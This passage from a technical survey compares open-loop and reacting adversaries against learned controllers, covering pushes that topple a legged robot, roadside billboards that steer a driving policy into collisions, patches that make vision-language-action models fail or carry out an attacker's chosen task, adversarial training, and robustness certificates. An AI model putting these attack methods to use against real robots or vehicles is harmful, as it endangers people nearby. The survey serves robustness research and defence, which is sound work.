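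The widest gap between open-loop and closed-loop disturbances comes from tests on a legged robot. Shi and colleagues simulated an ANYmal walking forward under a basic learned controller and pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They tried four standard tests: a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions at the same rate, and a shove lasting a fifth of a second. None made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A trained adversary that read the robot's state and could change its push at every control step made it fall every time.

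Nobody had optimised the four standard pushes, so the result doesn't show that an optimised sequence prepared in advance would fail. Reacting to the robot isn't enough by itself either. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could watch the robot, push it and override its sideways and turning commands, but only three succeeded. For those three, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A trained adversary with similar limits, which could make only five changes a second and had no joint readings, needed 1.4 seconds.

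The adversary's goal also mattered. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary only to minimise the controller's reward, it never made the robot fall. A fall ends the run, so the adversary lowered the reward more by keeping the robot upright but walking badly, which loses the controller points at every step. Rewarding the adversary for falls, tilting and overloaded joints solved this.

Shi and colleagues tested a more robust controller, from a team that won a DARPA underground robotics contest. The adversary could falsify the velocity commands, falsify the orientation readings or push on the feet. Within the limits they set, no single one of these attacks made the robot fall, but any two together did. An adversary that could also sense the terrain turned the robot toward the edge of some stairs before toppling it, and on flat ground it toppled the robot without turning it first. It clearly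 used what it observed, though an attacker who knew the stairs and the starting position could have planned the same manoeuvre in advance.

### Billboards and patches

An attacker who controls a digital billboard can show either a fixed image or one that reacts to an approaching car. In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) simulated a billboard that used a camera to estimate the car's position and heading. The car's policy, trained by imitation, turned images from the car's own camera into steering and speed commands. The attacker knew the network and computed a picture for each stage of the approach, allowing for blur, changes in lighting and small errors in position.

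The attacker first tried to make a car driving straight swerve into the oncoming lane. A single picture failed, but a series of pictures matched to the car's position worked. In heavy rain and traffic, the same series made the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. The attacker's other aim was to make a car go straight when it should have turned right, and a single picture was enough to do this, even at dusk. Patel and colleagues describe these as demonstrations and give no success rates.

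The failure of a single picture shows that the image had to change during the approach, but not that the billboard needed a camera to track the car. If cars approached at a predictable speed, a video started at the right moment would have shown the same pictures at the same distances. The camera would be useful when cars came at different speeds or left the path that the attacker had planned for them.

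In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023) compared changing and static patches against image classifiers, mostly as the viewer approached. Patches that adapted to the viewer's position raised the rate of successful targeted attacks by more than 10% overall, and by up to 15% for some kinds of object. The advantage was less clear once they accounted for the chance that a defender would notice the attack. No controller acted on the classifier's output, so a misclassification couldn't change the next view as it would in a self-driving car.

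In most tests on vision-language-action models, both kinds of adversary cause failure so often that the results can't show which does more damage. In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed patch called UADA with their own attack, which computes a new perturbation for every frame. They tested OpenVLA on four sets of simulated tasks, with 500 trials per set. The model failed 23.5% of the time without an attack and every time under either attack.

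The two attacks tied under very different conditions. The patch could change its part of the image without limit, and its designers optimised it using the whole policy. The frame-by-frame attack could change each pixel by only 4 of 255 levels, and it used only the part of the network that processes images. Making the patch took about 15 hours on a powerful graphics processor for one set of tasks, and showing it needs no further computation. The frame-by-frame attack used six gradient steps per frame, at about 0.06 seconds each, so it would need some 150,000 frames to use as much computation as the patch. Its failure rate was 91% with four steps per frame instead of six, and 39% with a limit of 2 levels and fewer steps. A test at those weaker settings could have ranked the two attacks if the patch had faced similar restrictions.

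Attack scores from the same benchmark can't always be compared directly. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports scores against OpenVLA of 100% for the UADA patch and 17% for a standard gradient attack, but the patch's score counts failed tasks, while the gradient attack's score counts how often the robot froze. The gap between them is therefore not evidence that the fixed patch does more damage.

### What the gaps measure

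In most of these comparisons, the reacting adversary could vary its perturbation over time and the fixed one couldn't. A small calculation separates the effect of reacting from the effect of varying over time. It uses the overcorrecting loop x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t), which starts at zero. The adversary's pushes are at most 1 in size, and an extra random push of +2 or −2 is added during the first step. The score is the square of the state after two steps.

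| Adversary | Pushes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, then 1 | 3.25 |
| Best timed sequence | 1, then −1 | 6.85 |
| Best reacting rule | 1, then whichever way moves the state further out | 8.65 |

The score is 5.4 higher with the last adversary than with the first. Two thirds of that increase comes from changing the push over time, which a prepared sequence can also do, and only the remaining 1.8 comes from seeing the state. Testing only these two adversaries would wrongly attribute the whole increase to reacting. Jin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues all compared equivalents of these two.

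The tests also differ in other ways:

| Test | Fixed side | Reacting side | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | One pattern | New perturbation for each frame | Looser size limit for the generator, extra time for the gradient attack |
| Agents with memory | One pattern | Five methods | Different goals and search methods, same size limit |
| Linear plants | Sine wave tuned to the uncontrolled plant | Rules that use the run so far | Knowledge of the loop, same size of push |
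| Legged robot | Constant or random pushes | Trained network | No optimisation on the fixed side, same force limit |
| Billboard | One picture | A picture for each position | No success rates |
| Vision-language-action model | Patch with no pixel limit | At most 4 levels per pixel | Access to the policy, hours of preparation |

Search effort may be the largest of these confounds. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds fixed perturbations in two ways, both limited to 8 levels per pixel. The aim is to make a robot do a different task from the one its user requested, such as opening a drawer instead of pushing a plate. The usual method records the robot doing the attacker's task and searches for a pattern that reproduces those actions on the recorded images. The paper's method, TRACO, runs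 the robot with the current pattern and finds the point where the robot stops making progress toward the attacker's task. It then computes what the policy would do from there under the attacker's instruction, adjusts the pattern to produce those actions, and repeats.

Across five policies, the redirected robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 46.9% of runs with the usual method and 85.2% with TRACO. In scenes that neither method had used for its search, the figures were 43.2% and 75.9%. TRACO took 89 minutes of computing time per task instead of 396 on one of these policies, and 353 minutes instead of 513 on another policy in a separate patch test. Both methods produce an open-loop pattern. The "closed-loop" in the TRACO paper's title refers to the search. A better search added 38 percentage points to a fixed attack, while on Wang and colleagues' walking task, the best reacting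 attack beat the fixed pattern by three.

The gain was much smaller for patches covering part of the image. Average success rose from 46.6% to 53.5%, though success fell slightly for one policy. With a printed patch and a real robot arm, TRACO succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the older method in 4.

Closed-loop attacks can also suffer from poor searches. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD attack made a Pong policy lose by 21 points. Wang and colleagues' test includes PA-AD as the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but the agent there still won by 17. DreamerV3's memory may account for some of the difference. But Wang and colleagues describe a single network that outputs the whole perturbation, without PA-AD's split between a director and an actor. Sun and colleagues had found a similar method, training the attacker directly, almost useless on Pong images.

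Some reacting attacks also do less damage because their goals are short-sighted. In Crafter, the attack that most changed the agent's choice of actions did the least damage, removing 10% of the reward. The fixed pattern changed those choices the least but removed 30%. When a fixed pattern beats a greedy attack, the greedy attack has probably used its budget on changes that don't matter. A farsighted adversary with the same view of the run could still beat both.

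None of these studies compares an optimised open-loop sequence with an optimal closed-loop adversary under the same budget. Wang and colleagues come close by giving every attack the same pixel limit, but their open-loop attack is constant. Ghai and colleagues equalise the size of the disturbances and vary the open-loop one over time, but only as a sine wave. Their linear plants would suit a fuller test, because both the worst open-loop sequence and the worst closed-loop rule can be computed for them. The plants would need some random noise, since without it the two adversaries would do equal damage.

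With a neural policy, neither the best open-loop attack nor the best closed-loop attack can be computed, so a fair test would have to give the searches for both the same number of simulated steps and the same goal. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) suggests a useful intermediate attacker, who designs a static patch after seeing only the first few frames of a run. Wu and colleagues matched the size of the robot's errors across conditions in their patch experiment, and similar controls would help when comparing open-loop and closed-loop attacks.

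The legged robot would be a good first subject, because a fall is unambiguous and the reported gap is as wide as possible. If a single fixed sequence of pushes, optimised over many starting positions, also toppled the robot, that would show that the standard tests failed to topple it because their pushes were poorly chosen, not because the pushes couldn't react to the robot's movements.

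## Does training against adversaries protect a controller from both kinds?

Training against adversaries usually makes a controller harder to disturb, but doesn't fully protect it from either kind, because the controller is trained only against adversaries that the training algorithm can find. If the algorithm could find the strongest closed-loop adversary, protecting the controller against it would also protect against open-loop adversaries, because a closed-loop adversary can always apply a fixed sequence of perturbations.

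When there is randomness, a controller that withstands every open-loop perturbation can still fail against a closed-loop one. In the earlier two-step example with a random push of ±2, a designer might require an average score below 7. The controller would meet that requirement against every fixed sequence, since the worst one produces an average of 6.85, but not against an adversary that sees the state, which would raise the average to 8.65.

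Nobody can check every closed-loop adversary of a neural policy, so the reward a controller earns in adversarial training is hard to interpret. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that a high reward may mean only that the adversary was weak, and a low reward may mean only that the controller was weak. Instead of relying on this reward, they chose their training settings by testing each controller on robots with altered mass and friction.

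### Random disturbances

The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws properties such as mass and friction at random for each simulated run. The draws don't depend on what the controller does, so the controller trains against an open-loop disturbance. The algorithm maximises the average reward over the draws, which can be high even if the controller performs poorly in part of the range.

Vinitsky and colleagues randomised the mass and friction of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, during training. Varying friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times a reference value, along with mass, cut the average score from 5,659 to 3,864, even though the test used the same range as the training. The policy had learned to run well at low friction and badly elsewhere. When they changed the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, randomisation produced the most robust policy of those they compared.

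Adding random noise to the controller's actions during training is just as unreliable. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, the noise raised one Ant policy's score under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,130, but on Walker2d, with a different training algorithm, it lowered the score from 1,319 to 899.

### Training against an opponent

In 2017 two groups replaced random disturbances with adversarially chosen ones. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) used the policy's gradient to find changes of state, mass or friction that would make its actions larger, since large actions can destabilise a robot. The method kept the changes physically plausible, for example by keeping mass and friction within 50% of their normal values. The probability of a perturbation at each training step started near zero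 and rose every 200 rounds. The policies could not learn without this gradual increase.

On a pole-balancing task, the adversarially trained policy withstood random changes of state much better than a policy trained on random changes. But when adversarial changes came more often than they had in training, the randomly trained policy did better. For changes of mass and friction, Mandlekar and colleagues found no clear benefit from adversarial training over random training. Results varied so much that they trained 15 policies of each type and compared only the best.

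Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the adversary as well. Their adversary is a second neural network that reads the robot's state and applies forces to chosen points, such as the feet. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the controller to raise its reward.
2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary to lower that reward.

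After 500 rounds, the controllers handled new adversaries and changes in mass and friction better than conventionally trained ones. The best ones also did well without any disturbance, scoring 5,854 on Walker2d and 3,590 on Hopper, compared with 5,418 and 3,614 for conventional training. Pinto and colleagues warned that a controller could overfit to an adversary that never changed and that too strong an adversary would make learning unstable, and later researchers encountered both problems.

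### How alternating training becomes unstable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this alternation can fail even with a linear plant and exact gradients. One of their examples is

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

The controller's loss at each step is x² + u² − 2.07w², where the last term penalizes the adversary for its force w. Suppose training starts from the policy u = 4.6x, which reduces the state x to 0.63x at each step and is stable without a disturbance. A steady push then adds about 1.76 times as much to the loss as the penalty subtracts. The adversary can always gain by pushing harder, so it has no best response, and training it makes the loop unstable.

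A more robust starting policy, u = 6.6x, avoids this problem but can run into another. The adversary now has a best response, w = 2.56x, but if the algorithm freezes that rule and trains the controller against it for long enough, the loop becomes unstable again. This happens because the penalty on the adversary's force is subtracted from the controller's loss. Under the frozen rule, that penalty is 13.6x² per step, while keeping the state at a constant size adds only about 9.6x² per step to the loss. The controller can therefore lower its loss by keeping the state from dying away.

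Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to change the controller one small step at a time and fully retrain the adversary after each step. They prove that this reaches the minimax controller if the first controller already has a low enough H-infinity gain, and that every controller along the way is stable against its worst disturbance. If the first controller's gain is too high, they lower it before adversarial training begins. The proof covers only linear plants, and there is no equally simple test for whether a walking robot's starting policy is safe.

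Others have restrained the adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that when a plant is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They therefore constrain the adversary to keep the system stable during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes several methods that gradually make the adversary stronger or the task harder. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) changes the game so that one side commits first, taking the other's response into account.

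### Overfitting to one adversary

A controller can also learn to counter one adversary and become easier to disturb in other ways. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), and the push w(t) is always +1 in training. The controller can learn to add a constant −1 to its action, which cancels the push. If the push then disappears, the state drifts toward −10. If it reverses, the state drifts toward −20, twice as far as the worst push could have moved it before training.

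Vinitsky and colleagues give a similar example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. They tested for the problem by swapping adversaries between training runs. Controllers trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, which had the same limits and differed only in their random starting point.

The proposed remedy is to train several adversaries at once and pick one at random for each run. In the scalar example, if the push is +1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, a constant offset hurts as often as it helps, so training removes it. The table shows average scores on robots with altered friction in individual body parts, which none of the controllers had encountered in training.

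| Robot | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The adversary populations matched domain randomisation on Hopper and avoided its failure on HalfCheetah, but on Ant they did almost no better than a single adversary. On Hopper, scores fell with more than about three adversaries, perhaps because each one had fewer runs to learn from. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) instead uses one adversary that sometimes plays the average of its past strategies.

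These controllers had no memory, so they couldn't identify their adversary. A controller that remembers its last state and action can calculate the last push on the scalar plant and cancel a steady wind from either side. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* notes that a modeller can allow for this by adding the adversary's last move to the state.

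### Perturbations that change slowly

Cancelling the last push helps only if the next one is similar. Real wind rarely reverses from one control step to the next, but a budget that applies to each step separately allows it to. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limit both the size of a perturbation p and how fast it changes:

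‖p(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖p(t+1) − p(t)‖ ≤ ε̄

The perturbation's size is limited to ε, and its change from one step to the next is limited to ε̄, usually a fifth of ε. A constant perturbation satisfies the second limit however small ε̄ is, while setting ε̄ to 2ε or more has no effect. The adversary can still react to the state, but not abruptly.

This limit exposed a weakness in the testing of earlier defences. Liang and colleagues attacked a policy trained with WocaR, one of the strongest existing methods, and did the most damage with ε̄ = 0.02 and less as they loosened the limit. But an adversary with a looser limit can use every perturbation available under a tighter one, so its best attack can't be weaker. The trained adversary must have searched less well with more options, and a test with only the looser limit would have overstated the policy's robustness.

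Their own training method, GRAD, keeps a growing set of controllers and a growing set of adversaries:

1. Play every controller against every adversary and record the average scores.
2. From these scores, calculate a mixture of controllers and a mixture of adversaries such that neither side gains by switching.
3. Train a new controller against the mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of controllers.
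4. Add both to their sets and repeat.

Mixtures prevent the endless switching that can occur when each side responds only to the other's latest move. In the earlier one-step game, for example, training against an equal mixture of the two pushes would lead the controller directly to the minimax action, u = 0.

GRAD scored 45% higher on average than the strongest earlier method across five simulated robots under slowly changing observation attacks. On a simulated humanoid whose actions were under attack, it led by 40% when the perturbations changed slowly and by 17% when they could change freely. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium, but only for runs of fixed length with a finite set of actions, so the proof does not cover these robots. Training both sets of policies also takes a lot of computation.

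### Evaluating the worst case directly

More recent work has tried to do without the second player. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, from July 2025, considers an adversary that adds an error δ to the controller's action, with no component larger than ε. Instead of training this adversary, the method learns the value of each action on the assumption that the worst errors will follow:

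Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ·E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)] ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The outer average is over possible next states, and the inner average is over the policy's random choice of action. The minimum is outside the inner average, so the adversary knows the state and the policy but not which action a randomised policy has just drawn.

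Repeating this update makes Q converge to the policy's true value under the best adversary, as with the Bellman equation for observation attacks. The algorithm then changes the policy to maximise the worst-case value and repeats both steps. If the calculations are exact, no round makes the policy worse against its best adversary, and the process converges to the most robust policy.

With neural networks, both Q and the search for the worst δ are approximate. The practical version also learns an ordinary Q, which assumes no attack, and trains the policy on a weighted combination of the two. When their gradients conflict, it removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. On Ant, leaving out this correction lowered the score under the strongest attack from 2,853 to 2,127.

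The table compares four ways of training a policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under the strongest of the attacks on the policy's actions.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Random action noise | Adversary trained alongside | Worst case evaluated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
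| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

The new method had the best scores throughout and avoided the large loss of ordinary performance that came from training an adversary alongside the controller. But the strongest attack cut the method's score by 54% on Ant and by about three quarters on the other robots. Under that attack, it beat the other methods by a small margin on every robot except Ant, where its lead was larger.

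Another test added full-size errors with random signs, which is an open-loop disturbance. The new Walker2d policy lost only 2% of its score, compared with 75% under the strongest attack, which reacts to the state. Training had protected the policy from random open-loop sequences, but not from planned ones. These policies are deterministic, and so is the simulator once a run has started. By the replay argument, an adversary that knew the starting state could write down the strongest attack's errors in advance and do the same damage.

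### Robustness at the expense of performance

Training against adversaries often lowers a controller's performance when there is no attack, and the retrained surgical policy that completed only three trials in ten is an extreme case. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, investigates why the loss is so large when the training uses the strongest observation adversary. It assumes that no false reading within the adversary's budget would change which action is best. The best policy without an attack can then take the same action for every such reading, so it is also the best policy under attack, and in principle robustness requires no loss of ordinary performance.

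In practice, training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. The strongest adversary barely lowers the scores of robust policies but greatly lowers those of vulnerable ones, so the policies between two robust ones score much worse than either. Training that starts near a low-scoring robust policy therefore stops there, because reaching a better one would mean passing through worse policies. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor policy.

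The proposed solution, BARPO, trains against a weaker adversary. At each step, it picks the false reading that most changes the policy's action probabilities, regardless of the effect on reward. This adversary is greedy, like the attacks that often miss the worst perturbation, but it leaves shallower valleys. The full method also mixes in some ordinary training. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score across six kinds of observation attack.

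| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary lowered the ordinary score by 32% to 72%. BARPO recovered most or all of that loss, and its policies also scored higher under attack. Even without the ordinary training that BARPO mixes in, training against its weaker adversary raised ordinary scores by 75% to 156% and worst-case scores by 4% to 209%, compared with training against the strongest one.

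A weaker training adversary can therefore produce a controller that does better against strong ones. But this observation about training establishes no limit on the damage a new adversary could do. BARPO's policies still lost between 34% and 64% of their scores under the worst of the six attacks.

### When a random policy is the best defence

If a false reading within the budget can change which action is best, the controller may have to give up some performance when it isn't under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' ring of three states, the controller should move on from state 1 and stay in the other two. False readings cut the best policy's reward from 100 to 0, and any other deterministic policy that reacts to its readings also gets 0.

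The attack has no effect on a policy that always takes the same action, but from state 1, always staying earns nothing and always moving on earns only about 34. The fair coin, which also ignores the reading, earns 50. A coin weighted to move on 20% of the time earns about 59 from state 1 and slightly more from the other states.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy without memory is best from every starting state in this example. Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, but a policy must sometimes move on to earn anything from state 1. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves similar results for several controllers working together. A designer may therefore have to maximise the average reward over likely starting states.

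Random choice also lowers the reward when there is no attack, with the weighted coin earning about 60 and a policy that acts directly on its sensor readings earning 100. A smaller attack budget reduces this loss, because the controller needs to randomise only where an allowed false reading could change the best action.

A controller with memory can sometimes resist observation attacks without giving up any reward. The ring's transitions are deterministic, so a controller that knew its starting state could ignore its sensors, count its own moves and earn the full 100 under any observation attack. But this controller would be open-loop, so it could not correct itself if something pushed it into a different state.

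## Which guarantees hold against an adversary that reacts?

A guarantee against a reacting adversary has to hold for every rule the adversary could follow within its budget. Four methods can provide one, under different assumptions. Randomised smoothing bounds the harm from false observations, set-based proofs and differential games bound the effect of limited disturbances on the plant, and robust Markov decision processes cover changes in the plant's transition probabilities.

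Attacks can't guarantee a controller's performance against an adversary that reacts, however many of them fail. If the strongest known attack cuts the controller's score from 100 to 60, the worst case is 60 or lower. If a proof also shows that no adversary can push the score below 40, the worst case is between 40 and 60.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* tested a pole-balancing controller with random and planned sensor errors. A tester who saw only the random errors might have put the chance of a larger tilt at one in a million, but the planned errors tilted the pole much further.

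### Hiding the adversary's change in noise

In randomised smoothing, the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. If the adversary shifts an observation by much less than σ, the distribution of noisy observations stays almost the same, so the policy can't behave very differently. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this idea to prove a guarantee for image classifiers. Their proof requires the adversary to shift every possible noisy input by the same amount.

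A reacting adversary can break that requirement. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows this with a two-step run. Suppose both true readings are 0, and the controller's first action reveals whether its first noisy reading was positive. The adversary shifts the second reading up by 1 if the first was positive and down by 1 otherwise. On a plot with the first noisy reading on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the points in the right half move up and those in the left half move down. The resulting distribution isn't a shifted copy of the original, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

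Kumar and colleagues get around this by proving an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Their adversary can use all earlier states, actions and noisy observations, as well as the current state and observation. It can't see the noise that the controller is about to add. Its changes over the whole run have a total L2 size of at most B. In outline, the proof works like this:

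1. Replace any adversary that acts at random with a deterministic one. As in the replay argument, the adversary gains nothing by tossing coins.
2. Let the adversary spend all its remaining budget on its last change. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so only the size of this change matters in the worst case. The adversary may as well put it all into the first number of the observation.
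3. Merge the last two changes. The last one now depends only on the remaining budget, and no longer on how the noise turned out one step earlier. A single change of the same combined size at the earlier step therefore does as much harm as the two together. Repeat this until only the first step is left.

The adversary that remains puts its whole budget into one number of the first observation and then does nothing, which makes it open-loop. On a particular task, reacting may still help an adversary, but it can't push the result below the bound for this fixed change. If the smoothed policy reaches some target score with probability p when there is no attack, then under attack it reaches that score with probability at least

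Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For example, suppose a smoothed policy succeeds in 95% of undisturbed runs and σ is 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. For a budget of B = 0.2, B/σ is 1 and Φ(1.645 − 1) is 0.74, so no adversary with that budget can reduce the success rate below 74%. The guaranteed rate falls to 36% for a budget of 0.4 and to 9% for 0.6.

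Improving this bound requires an assumption about the task. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy takes the right action only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. In that game, the adversary's success exactly matches the bound.

The smoothing experiments used two simple control problems, Cartpole and Mountain Car, the Atari game Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. The Atari games repeated some moves at random, so a controller couldn't succeed by replaying a memorised sequence. Each certificate used 10,000 undisturbed runs and held with 95% confidence. In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed controller's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an ordinary controller earned under attack. Attacks on the smoothed controllers did much less harm than the bound allows, but it's unclear whether the bound was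 loose for these tasks or the attacks were weak.

The guarantee weakens as runs get longer. In a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the guaranteed score fell below what an undefended controller achieved under attack. The bound is loose for Pong because it also covers tasks in which one early change ruins everything afterwards, whereas each point in Pong is nearly independent of the previous ones.

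A limit on the whole run also excludes many attacks that are small in each frame. Tekgul and Marchal's fixed patterns changed each pixel by up to 0.01 of the brightness range. If every pixel of an 84-by-84 image changes by that much, the L2 size is 0.84 per frame, or 8.4 over 100 frames. To bring B/σ down to 1, the controller would need noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 in pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, which would hide almost all of the game from the policy. So a proof that covers reacting adversaries may not cover a simple open-loop one with a larger budget.

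Earlier certificates showed that no allowed change to an observation could alter the policy's action. If this holds at every step, it covers both open-loop and closed-loop adversaries. But the certificate is useless if the action might change at even one step, including one where the action hardly matters, such as when the ball in Pong is moving away. Certifying the total reward avoids this problem.

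*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates a lower bound on the average reward directly from the distribution of rewards in undisturbed runs. The paper reports tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues for L2 budgets, and extends the method to L1 limits on observation changes and to limits on the number of altered actions. It also notes that a competing certificate from 2021 covers only non-adaptive adversaries, so a buyer can't tell from the word "certified" alone whether a controller can withstand an adversary that reacts.

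### A set the state can't leave

Another kind of proof shows that the plant's state can never leave a certain set once it is inside. For the loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where the adversary chooses w(t) with |w(t)| ≤ 1, one such set is |x| ≤ 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The proof covers every permitted w(t) from every state in the set, so the guarantee holds however the adversary chooses w(t), even if it is clairvoyant.

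This proof covers both open-loop and closed-loop adversaries, as does a bound on the H-infinity gain. If random forces also act on the plant, they have to be treated as part of the disturbance, which works only if they are bounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof doesn't cover it.

A neural policy makes the set harder to find because the proof requires a bound on the network's output. The 2019 *Verification* paper splits the policy into a linear part and a remainder, and uses a network certification tool to bound the remainder over a range of readings. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the tool certifies that the policy's action is within 0.1 of −0.3x whenever |x| ≤ 12. The remainder then acts like an extra push of at most 0.1, which brings the total push to at most 1.1. A state that starts within 11 stays within 11, because 0.9 × 11 + 1.1 = 11. The proof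 is complete because 11 is inside the range that the tool checked.

If the remainder could be as large as 0.3, the same calculation would give 13, which is outside the checked range. The algorithm would then keep widening the range and rerunning the tool until the set fits inside the range or becomes larger than the designer allows.

The split prevents a common cause of overly cautious bounds. Suppose a tool tracks only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and u (−0.3 to 0.3). It must allow for both being at their maximum, so its upper bound on 1.2x + u is 1.5. In fact, u always has the opposite sign from x, and the sum never exceeds 0.9. Over ten steps, the range-only calculation expands the set to 58 times its original size, while the set of real states shrinks to about a third of its original size.

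On the balancing pole, the older approach, which treated the whole remainder as a single gain, could certify sensor errors of at most 0.014 degrees, however much tilt the designer allowed. With a tilt limit of 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large. For a sensor error of 0.07 degrees, the planned attack and the new certificate together place the largest possible tilt between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the attack and the certificate gave almost the same tilt, so both were close to the true worst case.

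These figures apply to a linearised model of the cart and a network with only 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Calculating a network's exact range of outputs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Most tools instead calculate an outer limit, which tends to loosen as networks get deeper. The proof doesn't need a smooth policy, and it also worked when the network's output was rounded to discrete levels.

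### Games against a disturbance

Differential games treat the controller and the disturbance as opponents in continuous time, and the theory needs a precise definition of reacting. Elliott and Kalton's 1972 definition uses non-anticipative strategies. Such a strategy maps the controller's actions over time to a disturbance over time, and if two sequences of actions are identical up to time t, the resulting disturbances must also be identical up to time t. The adversary can therefore respond to the controller's past and current actions, but not to future ones.

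The advantage of seeing the opponent's current action can depend on how often the controller updates. Suppose the controller and the adversary each choose a speed between −1 and 1, and the state moves at the sum of the two, starting from 0. The controller wants to keep the state near 0 and updates its action 20 times per second. If the controller commits first, the adversary can move the state 0.05 away from 0 before the next update. If the controller sees the adversary's choice first, it can cancel it. At 1,000 updates per second, an adversary that chooses second can move the state only 0.001 between updates.

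Now suppose the state moves at speed |u − w| instead. A controller that sees w can match it, and the state stays still. A controller that commits first does best with u = 0, and the adversary then chooses 1 or −1 and moves the state by 1 every second. Faster updates don't help. Isaacs' condition separates these two cases. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x, u, w), it requires

max over u of min over w of p·f(x, u, w) = min over w of max over u of p·f(x, u, w)

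for every state x and every direction p. If this holds, along with some technical assumptions, the order of moves doesn't affect the value of the game. It holds whenever the action and the disturbance make separate contributions to the motion, as a motor and a gust of wind usually do.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses such a game to find every state from which some controller can stay safe. In discrete time, let g(x) be the distance from failure, with a negative value if the controller has already failed. The value of a state is then

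V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

and the safe states are those where V(x) is at least 0. The controller commits to u first, so the guarantee covers adversaries that can see its current action.

Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the motor can apply at most 2, the adversary can push with at most 1, and the controller fails if |x| exceeds 8. The safe states are those with |x| ≤ 5. If x = 5, full correction against the worst push makes the next state 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If x = 5.1, the state grows even under full correction against the same push, and it passes 8 after 19 steps.

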